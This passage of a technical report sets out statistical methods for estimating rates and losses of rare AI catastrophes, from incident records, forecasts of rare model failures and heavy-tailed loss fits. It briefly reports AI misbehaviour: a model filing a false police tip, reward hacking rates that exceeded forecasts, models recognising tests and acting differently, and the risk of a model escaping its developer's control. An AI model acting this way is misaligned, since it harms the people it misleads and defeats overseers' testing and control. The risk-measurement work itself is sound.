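Another option is to give ranges for the prior's mean and weight, as Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues do for failures that recur. For example, specialists might propose prior rates between 0.1 and 1 event a year, which the analyst treats as worth between one and five years of observation. If two events occur in five years, the posterior mean lies between 0.25 and 0.7, so the upper end is 2.8 times the lower. If none occur, it lies between 0.017 and 0.5, and the upper end is about 30 times the lower. Narrower ranges for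 the prior give a narrower range for the posterior mean. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that conservative answers approach the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

None of these methods corrects for a vague record. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. After one failure, an assessor who does not know which kind it was can regain 95% confidence if enough successes follow. An assessor who knows it was a false alarm may never regain it. If the prior allows good monitors that almost never raise false alarms, then in the worst case a good monitor would almost never have produced this failure, so confidence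 drops to zero and stays there. Confidence can recover only if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure. The vaguer record can therefore lead even a cautious assessor to a more optimistic conclusion. An AI incident log that records that a safeguard failed, but not how, could mislead assessors in the same way.

### When the rate is changing

All these estimates assume a constant rate. Suppose instead that the rate has doubled every year and now stands at r. Over the past five years, the expected number of events is

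r × (1 − 1/32) / ln 2 ≈ 1.4r.

Setting this equal to the two observed events gives a current rate of about 1.4 a year, compared with 0.4 under a constant rate. If the doubling continued, the rate would average 2.1 over the sixth year. If the rate had instead halved every year, the same two events would imply a current rate of only 0.045. The highest of these three estimates of the current rate is more than thirty times the lowest. That range is wider than the 90% interval for a constant rate, which does not account for uncertainty about how the rate has changed.

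If the rate doubles every year, five years of history provide only as much information about the current rate as 1.4 years at that rate would. After five years without an event, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3/1.4, or about 2.1 events a year, compared with 0.6 under a constant rate.

The dates of two events are weak evidence about the trend. If both happened at the very end of the fifth year, the dates would be about 13 times as probable under yearly doubling as under a constant rate. If they happened at the ends of the first and third years, the dates would be one-fifth as probable under doubling. Dates in between, such as halfway through the third year and the end of the fourth, are about equally probable under both. An analyst therefore has to use outside evidence about the trend, such as growth in use or in the models' abilities, and show the result for several growth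 rates.

Risk can also change abruptly when a developer replaces one version with another. Zhao, Salako and colleagues examine a car that has completed the 69 million clean miles and then gets an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the car needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs another 19 million, and at 80% it needs another 170 million, more than double the original test. Old evidence therefore loses much of its value unless there is strong reason to think that the update did no harm. AI developers may release several versions in a year, and a new version can have abilities that its predecessor lacked.

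### Years, users or tasks

Part of the change may come from growing exposure, which an analyst can adjust for by dividing the number of events by a measure of exposure other than years, such as use. Suppose the use of AI in the invented example doubled every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 16 in the fifth, for a total of 31. Two events in 31 units is a rate of 0.065 per unit. At that rate, 32 units of use in the sixth year would lead to about 2.1 expected events, the same as when the rate itself doubled. Dividing by use assumes that the risk per unit of use is constant.

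That assumption may be no better than assuming a constant rate per year. In Trout and colleagues' index, incidents per unit of use fell while total incidents rose, so neither rate was constant.

The right denominator depends on how the event happens. For errors by AI agents, it is probably the number of tasks, perhaps weighted by their stakes. For an attack with a biological weapon, the number of people who want to carry one out matters more, and a hundred million new users with ordinary requests barely change that number. For a model that escapes its developer's control, much of the exposure may occur inside the company before any customer uses the model. For an outage at a shared provider, exposure depends on the number of providers and their years of operation. A single denominator for all AI catastrophes would mix hazards whose exposure grows at different speeds.

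Failures per task also invite the use of test results, though tasks in a test may differ from those in real use.

### Near misses

Near misses are far more common than catastrophes, so they seem an obvious way to enlarge a small record. *CUBICS* (2026), which deals with the safety of machine-learning components, lists them with tests and field data as evidence for safety claims. To use them, an analyst splits the event rate into two factors:

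event rate = rate of dangerous situations × chance that one becomes a catastrophe.

Suppose the invented record contained 38 near misses as well as the two events. There were then 40 dangerous situations in five years, so the first factor is fairly well known, at about 6 to 10 a year. But only two of the 40 became catastrophes, which is compatible with a second factor between about 1.5% and 13%. The event rate is therefore almost as uncertain as before. Near misses narrow the estimate only if there is separate evidence about the second factor, such as tests of the last safeguard.

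Engineers can sometimes get that evidence by examining components. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind a BMW automated driving system. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. With a flat prior, their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the whole car would require around 100 times as much data to support the same estimate.

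That result depends mainly on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If 1 pedestrian in 10,000 appeared in conditions that blinded all three sensors, the true failure rate would be about ten times the estimate, and a test with 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case. Safeguards around an AI model may share weaknesses in the same way, especially if one model monitors another of the same kind.

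Near misses are more useful for detecting a trend. If 40 dated incidents were spread over five years, about 8 would fall in the fifth year at a constant rate, and about 21 if the rate doubled every year. But the count also depends on who notices and reports them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn against basing safety claims for self-driving cars on the trend in disengagements, when a human driver takes over, because these could become less frequent if the car gets safer or if the driver trusts it more.

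*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal AI incident database modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others voluntarily report safety problems. Such a system is good at uncovering new kinds of failure, but to estimate a rate from it, an analyst would also need to know what share of incidents people report.

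### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that the historical record therefore understates the risk of such events, an effect they called the *anthropic shadow*. People can only look back on a past that somebody survived, so they would find no extinction in it whether extinction was likely or not, and they should not be reassured by finding none.

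Correcting for observer selection can change the estimate substantially. Suppose the rate of extinction events has a 10% chance of being 0.5 a year and a 90% chance of being 0.001. After five years of survival, an ordinary Bayesian update lowers the probability of the higher rate from 10% to 0.9%, and the mean rate falls from 0.051 to 0.0055. With a full correction for observer selection, survival is no evidence about the rate, so the mean stays at 0.051.

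Others, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), deny that any correction is needed. One argument is that a high rate would have made survival less likely, so survival is evidence against a high rate. Similarly, a prisoner who survives an execution because every marksman missed has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though a dead prisoner could not have concluded the opposite. The two sides disagree about whether analysts should take the existence of observers as given when they calculate how probable the record was.

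For a five-year record, the case against the correction looks stronger. The people making the estimate were alive at the start and could have calculated their chance of surviving under each rate, so they have no reason to ignore the outcome. The case is less clear for the distant past, before there were any observers. Either way, the correction hardly affects the invented example, because almost everyone would survive a typical billion-dollar event.

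### Why incident counts are not event rates

Public databases contain hundreds of AI incidents, far more than two events in five years, but what counts as an entry varies. In June 2026, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards logged a speech in which China's premier warned of AI risks. *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (OECD, 2026) classifies the speech as a "hazard" because it described credible future harm, although it mentioned no harm that had already happened. Such an entry may be useful to a policy researcher, but it should not be counted in the numerator of an event rate.

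Databases also miss real losses. The insurer Allianz Commercial warns, in a report summarized by IT-Online, that AI's part in a loss is often hard to identify and that insurers may record the loss under cyber, product liability or crime. If r is the share of events that reach a database, the recorded rate is r × λ, where λ is the true rate. A rise in r from 20% to 60% would triple the recorded rate even if λ did not change.

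This makes growth in the counts hard to interpret. The Allianz report cites 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025 from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, an average increase of 59% a year. Over five years, the lowest growth rate in Eling's four databases, 29.7% a year, multiplies the count by 3.7, and the highest, 62.2%, multiplies it by 11. If an analyst assumed that the event rate in the invented example grew this fast, two events in five years would imply a current rate of 0.7 or 1.1 a year. But according to Homeland Security News Wire, the figures reflect changes in database coverage and reporting as well as wider use.

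Even a perfect count of all incidents would not give the rate of billion-dollar ones. Allianz expects that the AI-related claims it describes, which include alleged failures of vehicle safety systems and lawsuits by shareholders, could together cost insurers around $100 million, a tenth of the threshold for a single event in the invented example. Estimating the rate of rare large losses from frequent small ones requires a severity distribution.

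Recent periods look safer than they were if incidents take time to surface. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

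If every event took two months to surface, a five-year record would effectively cover four years and ten months. Under a constant rate, it would miss about 3% of events. If the rate doubled every year, it would miss 11%, because more events would be recent. For a model released six months ago, a third of the record would be blank. A billion-dollar loss would rarely go unnoticed for two months, but investigators might need longer than that to establish that an AI system caused it. Insurers routinely add an allowance for losses that have happened but not yet been reported, based on how long past claims took to arrive. For AI incidents, that calculation would require the dates of both the event and its discovery, and it would still leave out events that nobody ever detects.

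## Extrapolating failure rates from tests to large-scale use

Incident records cover only what has already happened, but developers can also test a model before release and count its failures, such as giving a user dangerous instructions. However, tests include far fewer queries than large-scale use. Suppose a model fails once in ten million queries on average. A test of 10,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of containing no failures, while a billion queries would produce about 100 failures.

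After 10,000 queries without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, or as many as 300,000 failures in a billion queries. Measuring the true rate to within about 10% requires about 100 failures, which would take about a billion test queries if the rate is 1 in 10 million. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each query than whether the model passed or failed.

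### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A request that passes a single test may still have a small probability of producing a harmful answer.

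Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this probability the query's *elicitation probability*. They measure it for each query in a small test, then forecast the highest value among a much larger number of queries. They first convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of largest values, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly at high scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the score that only one query in n would exceed, which is their forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

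On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of failing, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. −ln p has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The next tenfold increase lowers it by another third, to 6.1, so the riskiest query in 10,000 should fail about once in 460 attempts. The riskiest in 100,000 should fail about once in 60.

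Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute, rather than of every possible harmful answer. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. A minority missed by far more, which raised the average error to about a factor of 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

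The expected number of failures is the sum of the elicitation probabilities of all the queries, so many queries with tiny probabilities can together contribute more than the riskiest query. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

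These forecasts cover at most about a thousandfold increase in scale. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. Jones and colleagues also give no uncertainty range, and they draw the test queries and the later ones from the same source.

A line that fits a small sample well can still give wrong forecasts at scale. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) examines forecasts of a related quantity, the share of tasks on which a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. The paper points out that the share still unsolved may be the sum of two power laws, one of which dominates at first and the other later. Suppose this share is 0.9/k + 0.1/√k. A straight line on logarithmic scales through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 0.02%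 of tasks remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts. The true figure is 0.11%, five times as high.

Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success probabilities of the individual tasks. Its predictions were much closer to the results of 10,000 attempts per task. But predictions for many attempts depend almost entirely on the curve's shape near zero, and a small sample contains little information about that region.

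### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Engineers who study the collapse of structures often break a rare failure into a chain of less rare events. If a failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000, they can define five stages, each of which one case in ten reaches from the stage before:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100,000.

A program draws thousands of random cases and keeps the 10% that come closest to failing. It then generates variations of these that are at least as close to failing, keeps the closest 10%, and repeats the process. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this method needs about 100,000 samples for this example, compared with 10 million for direct counting.

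The program needs a measure of how close a case is to failure. Wang and colleagues derive one by comparing a model's internal numerical representation of each case with labelled examples of failures and normal behaviour. They first tested this on a program that reads handwritten digits. As a reference, they made a million random alterations to each of 100 images, and the program misread 0.403% of the altered images on average. Their method's estimates were between 0.402% and 0.403%, while an older version gave 0.96%. However, a failure that happens about once in 250 cases is common enough to count directly.

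Their test on a language model is weaker evidence. To get the reference values, they multiplied the share of attack conversations in which the model broke its safety rules by an assumed share of attackers among all users, as low as 1 in 1,000. The estimates differed from these values by 2.6% on average, but the values had a margin of error of about 28%. The events were also rare mainly because of the small assumed share of attackers, since the attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time.

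The method also needs a correction factor, which Wang and colleagues estimate from labelled data. When they applied a factor estimated on one style of attack to a different style, the error was about 42%. Re-estimating the factor reduced the error to 2.9%, but a developer facing a new kind of attack would not at first have the labelled data to do this. The method's mathematical guarantee limits only overestimates, although underestimates are more dangerous when the loss could be catastrophic.

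Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a similar chain on much rarer events. Each event was a very small language model choosing one particular word or word fragment next, with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The reference values came from 4.3 billion random inputs. These would contain only about four occurrences of a one-in-a-billion event, so the rarest reference values are noisy.

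Older methods that search for inputs leading to the event often found none and so estimated its probability as zero. Another method overestimated the probability of the rarest events. The chain's estimates were closer to the reference values on average but more scattered. The chain generally did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, while the overestimating method did better when underestimates counted for much more.

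### Sampling from an altered model

Another approach is to sample from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and then correct for the alteration. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 50 such answers in 500 samples, the estimate for the original model is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. In general,

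estimated probability = (1/N) × Σ p(y)/q(y),

where N is the number of samples, the sum runs over the samples y that are failures, and p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of y under the original and the altered model.

Angell and colleagues checked such estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per query and generally got matching results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But if the failure probability is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one failure on average, so they cannot confirm estimates for much rarer failures.

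In the same experiments, Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording. A failure rate measured on one set of phrasings may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for people who ask in their own words.

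Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) provide the best check at very low probabilities in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They estimated the probabilities of 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular word somewhere in a short text, for which they could calculate precise reference values independently. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word at every step, so adding up the target word's probabilities until it first appears gives a good estimate even if the word never appears. For the rarest of these events, the reference values had standard errors of about 1%.

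For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, 95% of the estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 15, averaged over 60 events. For one range of rare events, the method used less than an 800th of the computation that direct counting would need, including the computation used to alter the model. When Yang and colleagues tried the sampling method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) on the same task, it found no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

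These results come from small models and texts of at most 50 words or word fragments. The frequency of real harms is harder to estimate because an event may come about in many ways. If 90% of the original model's failures came by one route and 10% by another, but the altered model almost always took the second route, most sets of samples would give an estimate about ten times too low. The estimates might also agree closely with one another, so the samples would not reveal the error.

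### When a test finds nothing

A test can also show zero failures because it has too few trials. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) studied how three small models explain the failure of a software tool. Mao made the tool fail at random at preset rates. Each of the three lowest rates had 30 test cells (combinations of model and test conditions) with 50 trials each. The chance that a cell contains no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of trials.

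| Failure rate | Chance that a cell is empty | Expected empty cells | Observed empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95.1% | 28.5 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 97.5% | 29.3 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 29.9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The empty cells contained no failures for the models to explain, so they appeared to confirm Mao's prediction that the models would explain less once failures became very rare. Mao calls this the *empty-tail artifact*. The cells at each rate also shared a random seed. If they therefore repeated the same sequence of draws, 30 empty cells were no more informative about the failure rate than one.

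If failures occur at rate p, a test needs about 3/p trials for a 95% chance of producing at least one (the rule of three). That is 30,000 trials for a rate of 1 in 10,000, and 30 million for 1 in 10 million. A report of no failures is therefore useful only if it gives the lowest rate that the test could have detected. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) set such a threshold in advance, about 3 in 100,000, for new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. A behaviour just below that rate could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

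### From test conditions to real use

Even a large enough test may not resemble real use. Testers often choose difficult queries, and models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid both problems. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next answer, and used the rate of misbehaviour to forecast the rate after release. They then compared these forecasts with the rates in actual use. Across several releases, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

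Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores it. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Assuming the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well overall, but the simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

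To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with conversations from after release. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one, for example in how tools worked. Without these differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The data left out business customers, the coding agent Codex and software that calls the models directly, so the error could be larger for autonomous agents in companies.

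### From failures to harmful events

A failure rate per query is not yet an event rate. To convert it, an analyst multiplies four factors:

events per year = queries per year × failures per query × share of failures that safeguards miss × chance that a missed failure causes the harm.

The table applies this to the invented example of two events in five years, each causing at least $1 billion in damage. The values are also invented to match the observed rate of 0.4 events a year. The last column shows how far the true value could plausibly lie above or below the central one.

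| Factor | Central value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per year | 1 trillion | Factor of 2 |
| Failures per query | 1 in 10 million | Factor of 10 |
| Share that safeguards miss | 1 in 100 | Factor of 5 |
| Chance of at least $1 billion in damage | 1 in 2,500 | Factor of 10 |
| Events per year | 0.4 | Factor of 40 |

The model fails 100,000 times a year, and safeguards miss 1,000 of these failures, which lead to an average of 0.4 events a year. If all four factors were at their upper ends, there would be 400 events a year, but that is unlikely if the errors are independent. If each factor is lognormal and its range covers 90% of the probability, the combined range is about 0.01 to 16 events a year. The record of two events gives a much narrower range, 0.11 to 1.11, if the rate is constant. Multiplying the factors is therefore most useful for failures that have not yet caused an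 event, or when use or safeguards are about to change.

Even if better tests established the exact failure rate per query, the combined uncertainty would fall only from a factor of 40 to a factor of 18. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the chance that a failure leads to harm, which none of these tests measures.

The factors may also be linked, because the safeguards can share the model's weaknesses. In deliberate misuse, an attacker can reword a request until it works, so the analyst should multiply the number of attackers by the chance that each eventually succeeds. With the rewording that had a 28% chance of a harmful answer, at least one of three attempts would succeed 63% of the time.

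Finally, one event may consist of many failures. A faulty update could make a model give thousands of wrong answers in a day, each doing little damage but together costing $1 billion. The rate of such events depends on how often faulty updates reach users and how long they go unnoticed, so the analyst has to estimate it per update rather than per query.

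## Losses dominated by the largest events

Expected annual loss is the event rate multiplied by the average loss per event. In the invented example of two events in five years, each causing at least $1 billion in damage, the average loss of $3 billion has so far been an assumption, and two events are too few to confirm it. When rare, very large losses account for most of the average, a small change in how quickly the probability of a loss falls with its size can multiply the expected annual loss.

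### The Pareto distribution

The simplest heavy-tailed severity distribution is the *Pareto distribution*. For events that cost at least m, it sets

chance that a loss exceeds x = (m/x)^α,

where α is the tail index. If m is $1 billion and α is 1.5, about 1 event in 32 costs more than $10 billion and 1 in 1,000 costs more than $100 billion. If α is 1.1, the figures are 1 in 13 and 1 in 158.

The mean severity is again the area under the curve. That is m up to the minimum loss, plus the integral of (m/x)^α from m to infinity, which equals m/(α − 1) if α is above 1. So

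mean severity = m × α / (α − 1).

A similar integral gives p^(1 − 1/α) as the share of the expected loss that comes from the most costly fraction p of events. The table applies both formulas to losses above $1 billion, using the invented rate of 0.4 events a year.

| Tail index | Median loss | Mean loss | Expected annual loss | Share from costliest 1% of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.6 billion | $3 billion | $1.2 billion | 22% |
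| 1.3 | $1.7 billion | $4.3 billion | $1.7 billion | 35% |
| 1.1 | $1.9 billion | $11 billion | $4.4 billion | 66% |
| 1.05 | $1.9 billion | $21 billion | $8.4 billion | 80% |

The mean in the last row is seven times the mean in the first, but the median is only about a fifth higher. A few ordinary events therefore give almost no information about which row applies.

### Why the average of a small sample is usually too low

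When losses have a heavy tail, the average of the recorded losses is usually lower than the true mean severity. At a tail index of 1.1, the true mean is $11 billion, but 93% of events cost less than that, and the average of two events falls below it about 92% of the time. In the other 8% of cases, at least one loss is so large that the average is usually far too high. These rare overestimates balance the many underestimates, but an analyst with a single record will probably underestimate the mean.

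A record of ten events is not much better. It has a 90% chance of including none of the costliest 1% of events, and the average loss in records without one is only about $3.8 billion. More data eventually corrects the error, but very slowly when the tail is heavy. Halving the typical error takes four times as many events for losses with a thin tail, eight times as many at a tail index of 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many at 1.1.

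If the index is below 1, the shortfall remains even when a natural maximum keeps the average finite. *Sampling from naturally truncated power laws* (2009) gives a formula for one such case, in which the chance that a sample of m members has a higher average than the population of M is about (2/π) × √(m/M). For 100 members out of 10,000, that is about 6%.

### Estimating the tail index from ten events

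Analysts therefore often estimate the tail index first and calculate the mean from it. For n losses x₁ to xₙ from a Pareto distribution with a known minimum m, the standard estimate is

α = n / [ln(x₁/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)].

Suppose the invented example continued for 25 years at 0.4 events a year and produced ten events, which cost $1.05, $1.2, $1.3, $1.5, $1.7, $2, $2.4, $3.2, $5 and $7 billion. The logarithms add up to 7.7, so the estimated index is 10/7.7, or 1.3. The ten losses average $2.6 billion, but a Pareto distribution with this index has a mean of $4.3 billion, because it includes the possibility of larger losses that have not happened yet.

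The standard error of the estimate is about α/√n, or 0.4, and a 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 2.0. Mean severity is $2 billion at the upper end of that interval and infinite at the lower end, unless there is a loss cap. Distinguishing an index of 1.3 from 1 with 95% confidence would take about 70 events, or 175 years of data at this rate. One more event could also change the conclusion, since the estimated index would fall to 0.95 if the eleventh event cost $50 billion.

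The estimate also tends to be too high. With ten events, it exceeds the true index by 11% on average, which makes the tail look thinner than it is. *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012) warns of the same tendency more generally and recommends limiting exposure to extreme losses so that less depends on the estimate.

### Peaks over threshold and the record of pandemics

Smaller losses are more common, so including them reduces the standard error, but they help only if they follow the same curve as the large ones. The *peaks-over-threshold* method therefore fits a curve only to losses above a chosen level. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied it to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least about 1,000 people. The Black Death accounts for nearly 40% of the deaths in their data.

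Cirillo and Taleb first had to choose a threshold above which to fit the tail. If it is too low, the fit includes ordinary events that follow a different pattern, and if it is too high, too few events remain. A plot of the estimated tail index against the number of largest losses used to calculate it can help. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, suggest looking for a stretch where the estimate stays roughly constant, typically within the largest 1% to 5% of losses. With 72 epidemics, 5% would be fewer than four, so Cirillo and Taleb had to include a much larger share. Their threshold of 200,000 deaths left 25 epidemics.

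Next, they fitted a *generalized Pareto distribution* to the amounts by which these epidemics exceeded the threshold. It sets

chance that the excess is more than y = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the curve approaches a power law with tail index 1/ξ. The justification is a theorem from the 1970s. For a wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold follow approximately this form, whatever the distribution looks like lower down. The theorem does not specify how high is high enough.

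Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, and β at about 1.2 million deaths. The tail index is therefore about 0.6, which would make the mean infinite if deaths had no upper limit. The world's population sets a maximum, so they transformed the data to account for it. The mean for epidemics above the threshold then came to 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million for a simple average of the 25.

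The third step is to check the fit. A common test plots the average excess over each threshold against the threshold, which should give a straight line. Chen and Wang point out that this test fails when the mean is infinite, which is when an analyst most needs it. An analyst can also compare the curve with the data. The curve predicts that 4.8 of the 72 epidemics would kill more than 10 million people, and five did.

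But other curves fit the same data. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, used a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. Its tail falls off faster than any power law, and its mean is finite. Corral then drew 72 artificial epidemics from this distribution, and they passed the tests for a power law about as well as the real ones. In both sets, the estimated tail index kept rising as the threshold rose, as it would for a lognormal distribution.

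Proving that a mean is finite is of little help in estimating it if the mean depends mostly on events of impossible size. Corral's lognormal has a mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the average of the 72 epidemics, and more than half of that mean comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive.

The last step is to extrapolate by multiplying the share of events above the threshold by the fitted curve. On Cirillo and Taleb's estimates, with the world population as the maximum, about 1 epidemic in 260 would kill at least a billion people. If ξ were one standard error lower and β unchanged, the share would be about 1 in 1,500. Cirillo and Taleb also randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that ξ was above 1 each time. This shows that errors in the historical records matter little, but it does not test how much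 the result depends on which epidemics happened to occur.

### A stable tail with a changing rate

Extrapolating to an annual frequency also requires knowing how many epidemics occur per year. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) estimated this rate separately from the tail in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They collected 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls, and measured each one's intensity in deaths per year as a share of the world population. They excluded later epidemics and any that vaccines or effective treatments had ended.

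A single generalized Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.71 fitted epidemic intensities across almost four orders of magnitude, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. Marani and colleagues therefore kept the intensity distribution fixed and let the rate change. Around 1918, an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu had a *return period* (the average time between events at least that intense) of 91 years. At the rate of epidemics between 2000 and 2019, the return period was 400 years (95% interval 332 to 489). It would fall to 127 years if new diseases emerged three times as often.

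The interval of 332 to 489 years is too narrow. Marani and colleagues calculated it by randomly changing each recorded intensity by up to 50%, so it covers errors in the records but not the sampling error in the fitted curve. For the 151 epidemics above their threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.2. Changing ξ by that amount in either direction, with the scale fixed, would change the return period to roughly 240 or 770 years.

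For AI, separating rate from severity is more useful than the numbers. An analyst could let the event rate grow with use and keep the tail index fixed, though nobody has centuries of AI incidents to check whether the tail is stable. The pandemic data might also help estimate how many people an engineered pathogen would kill once it was spreading, although an attacker could choose a pathogen for its lethality, and medicine has changed since 1945. Data on natural epidemics can't be used to estimate how often someone would succeed in releasing a pathogen with a model's help.

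Pathogens and self-copying malware can both cause heavy-tailed losses because they can grow exponentially. A modest difference in growth rate or time to containment then multiplies the final toll. Taleb (2020) notes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail even when the number of deaths follows a power law.

### Terrorist attacks as large as September 11

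The terrorism record has many more events. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 to examine whether the attacks of September 11, 2001 were improbable given the history of terrorism. The attack on New York killed 2,749 people by their count, and the next largest in the data killed about 500.

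They removed the New York attack so it would not influence the fit. They then drew a new set of attacks at random from the rest, allowing repeats, and fitted a curve to those that killed at least ten people. From the curve they calculated the chance of at least one attack of 2,749 deaths or more in the whole period. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. This procedure, called *bootstrapping*, shows how much the estimate would vary if history had produced a somewhat different set of attacks.

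The power law had a tail index of about 1.4. The lognormal and the stretched exponential fitted about as well, and statistical tests could not distinguish between the three.

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold of 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold re-estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
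| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

September 11 was therefore not a freak event under any of these curves. But the best estimates differ by a factor of three, and the intervals for the lognormal and the first power law do not overlap. An interval from a single curve leaves out uncertainty about which curve is right. Even letting the threshold vary made the interval for the power law more than twice as wide.

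Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack as large between 2012 and 2021. They put it at 19% to 46% with 2,000 deadly attacks a year, about the level of 2007, at 4% to 12% with 400 a year, and at 64% to 94% with 10,000. The number of attacks, which had varied twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, affected the forecast more than the choice of curve did. In her *Editorial* (2013) introducing a published discussion of the article, Paddock noted that commentators had questioned whether attacks are independent and come from one unchanging distribution.

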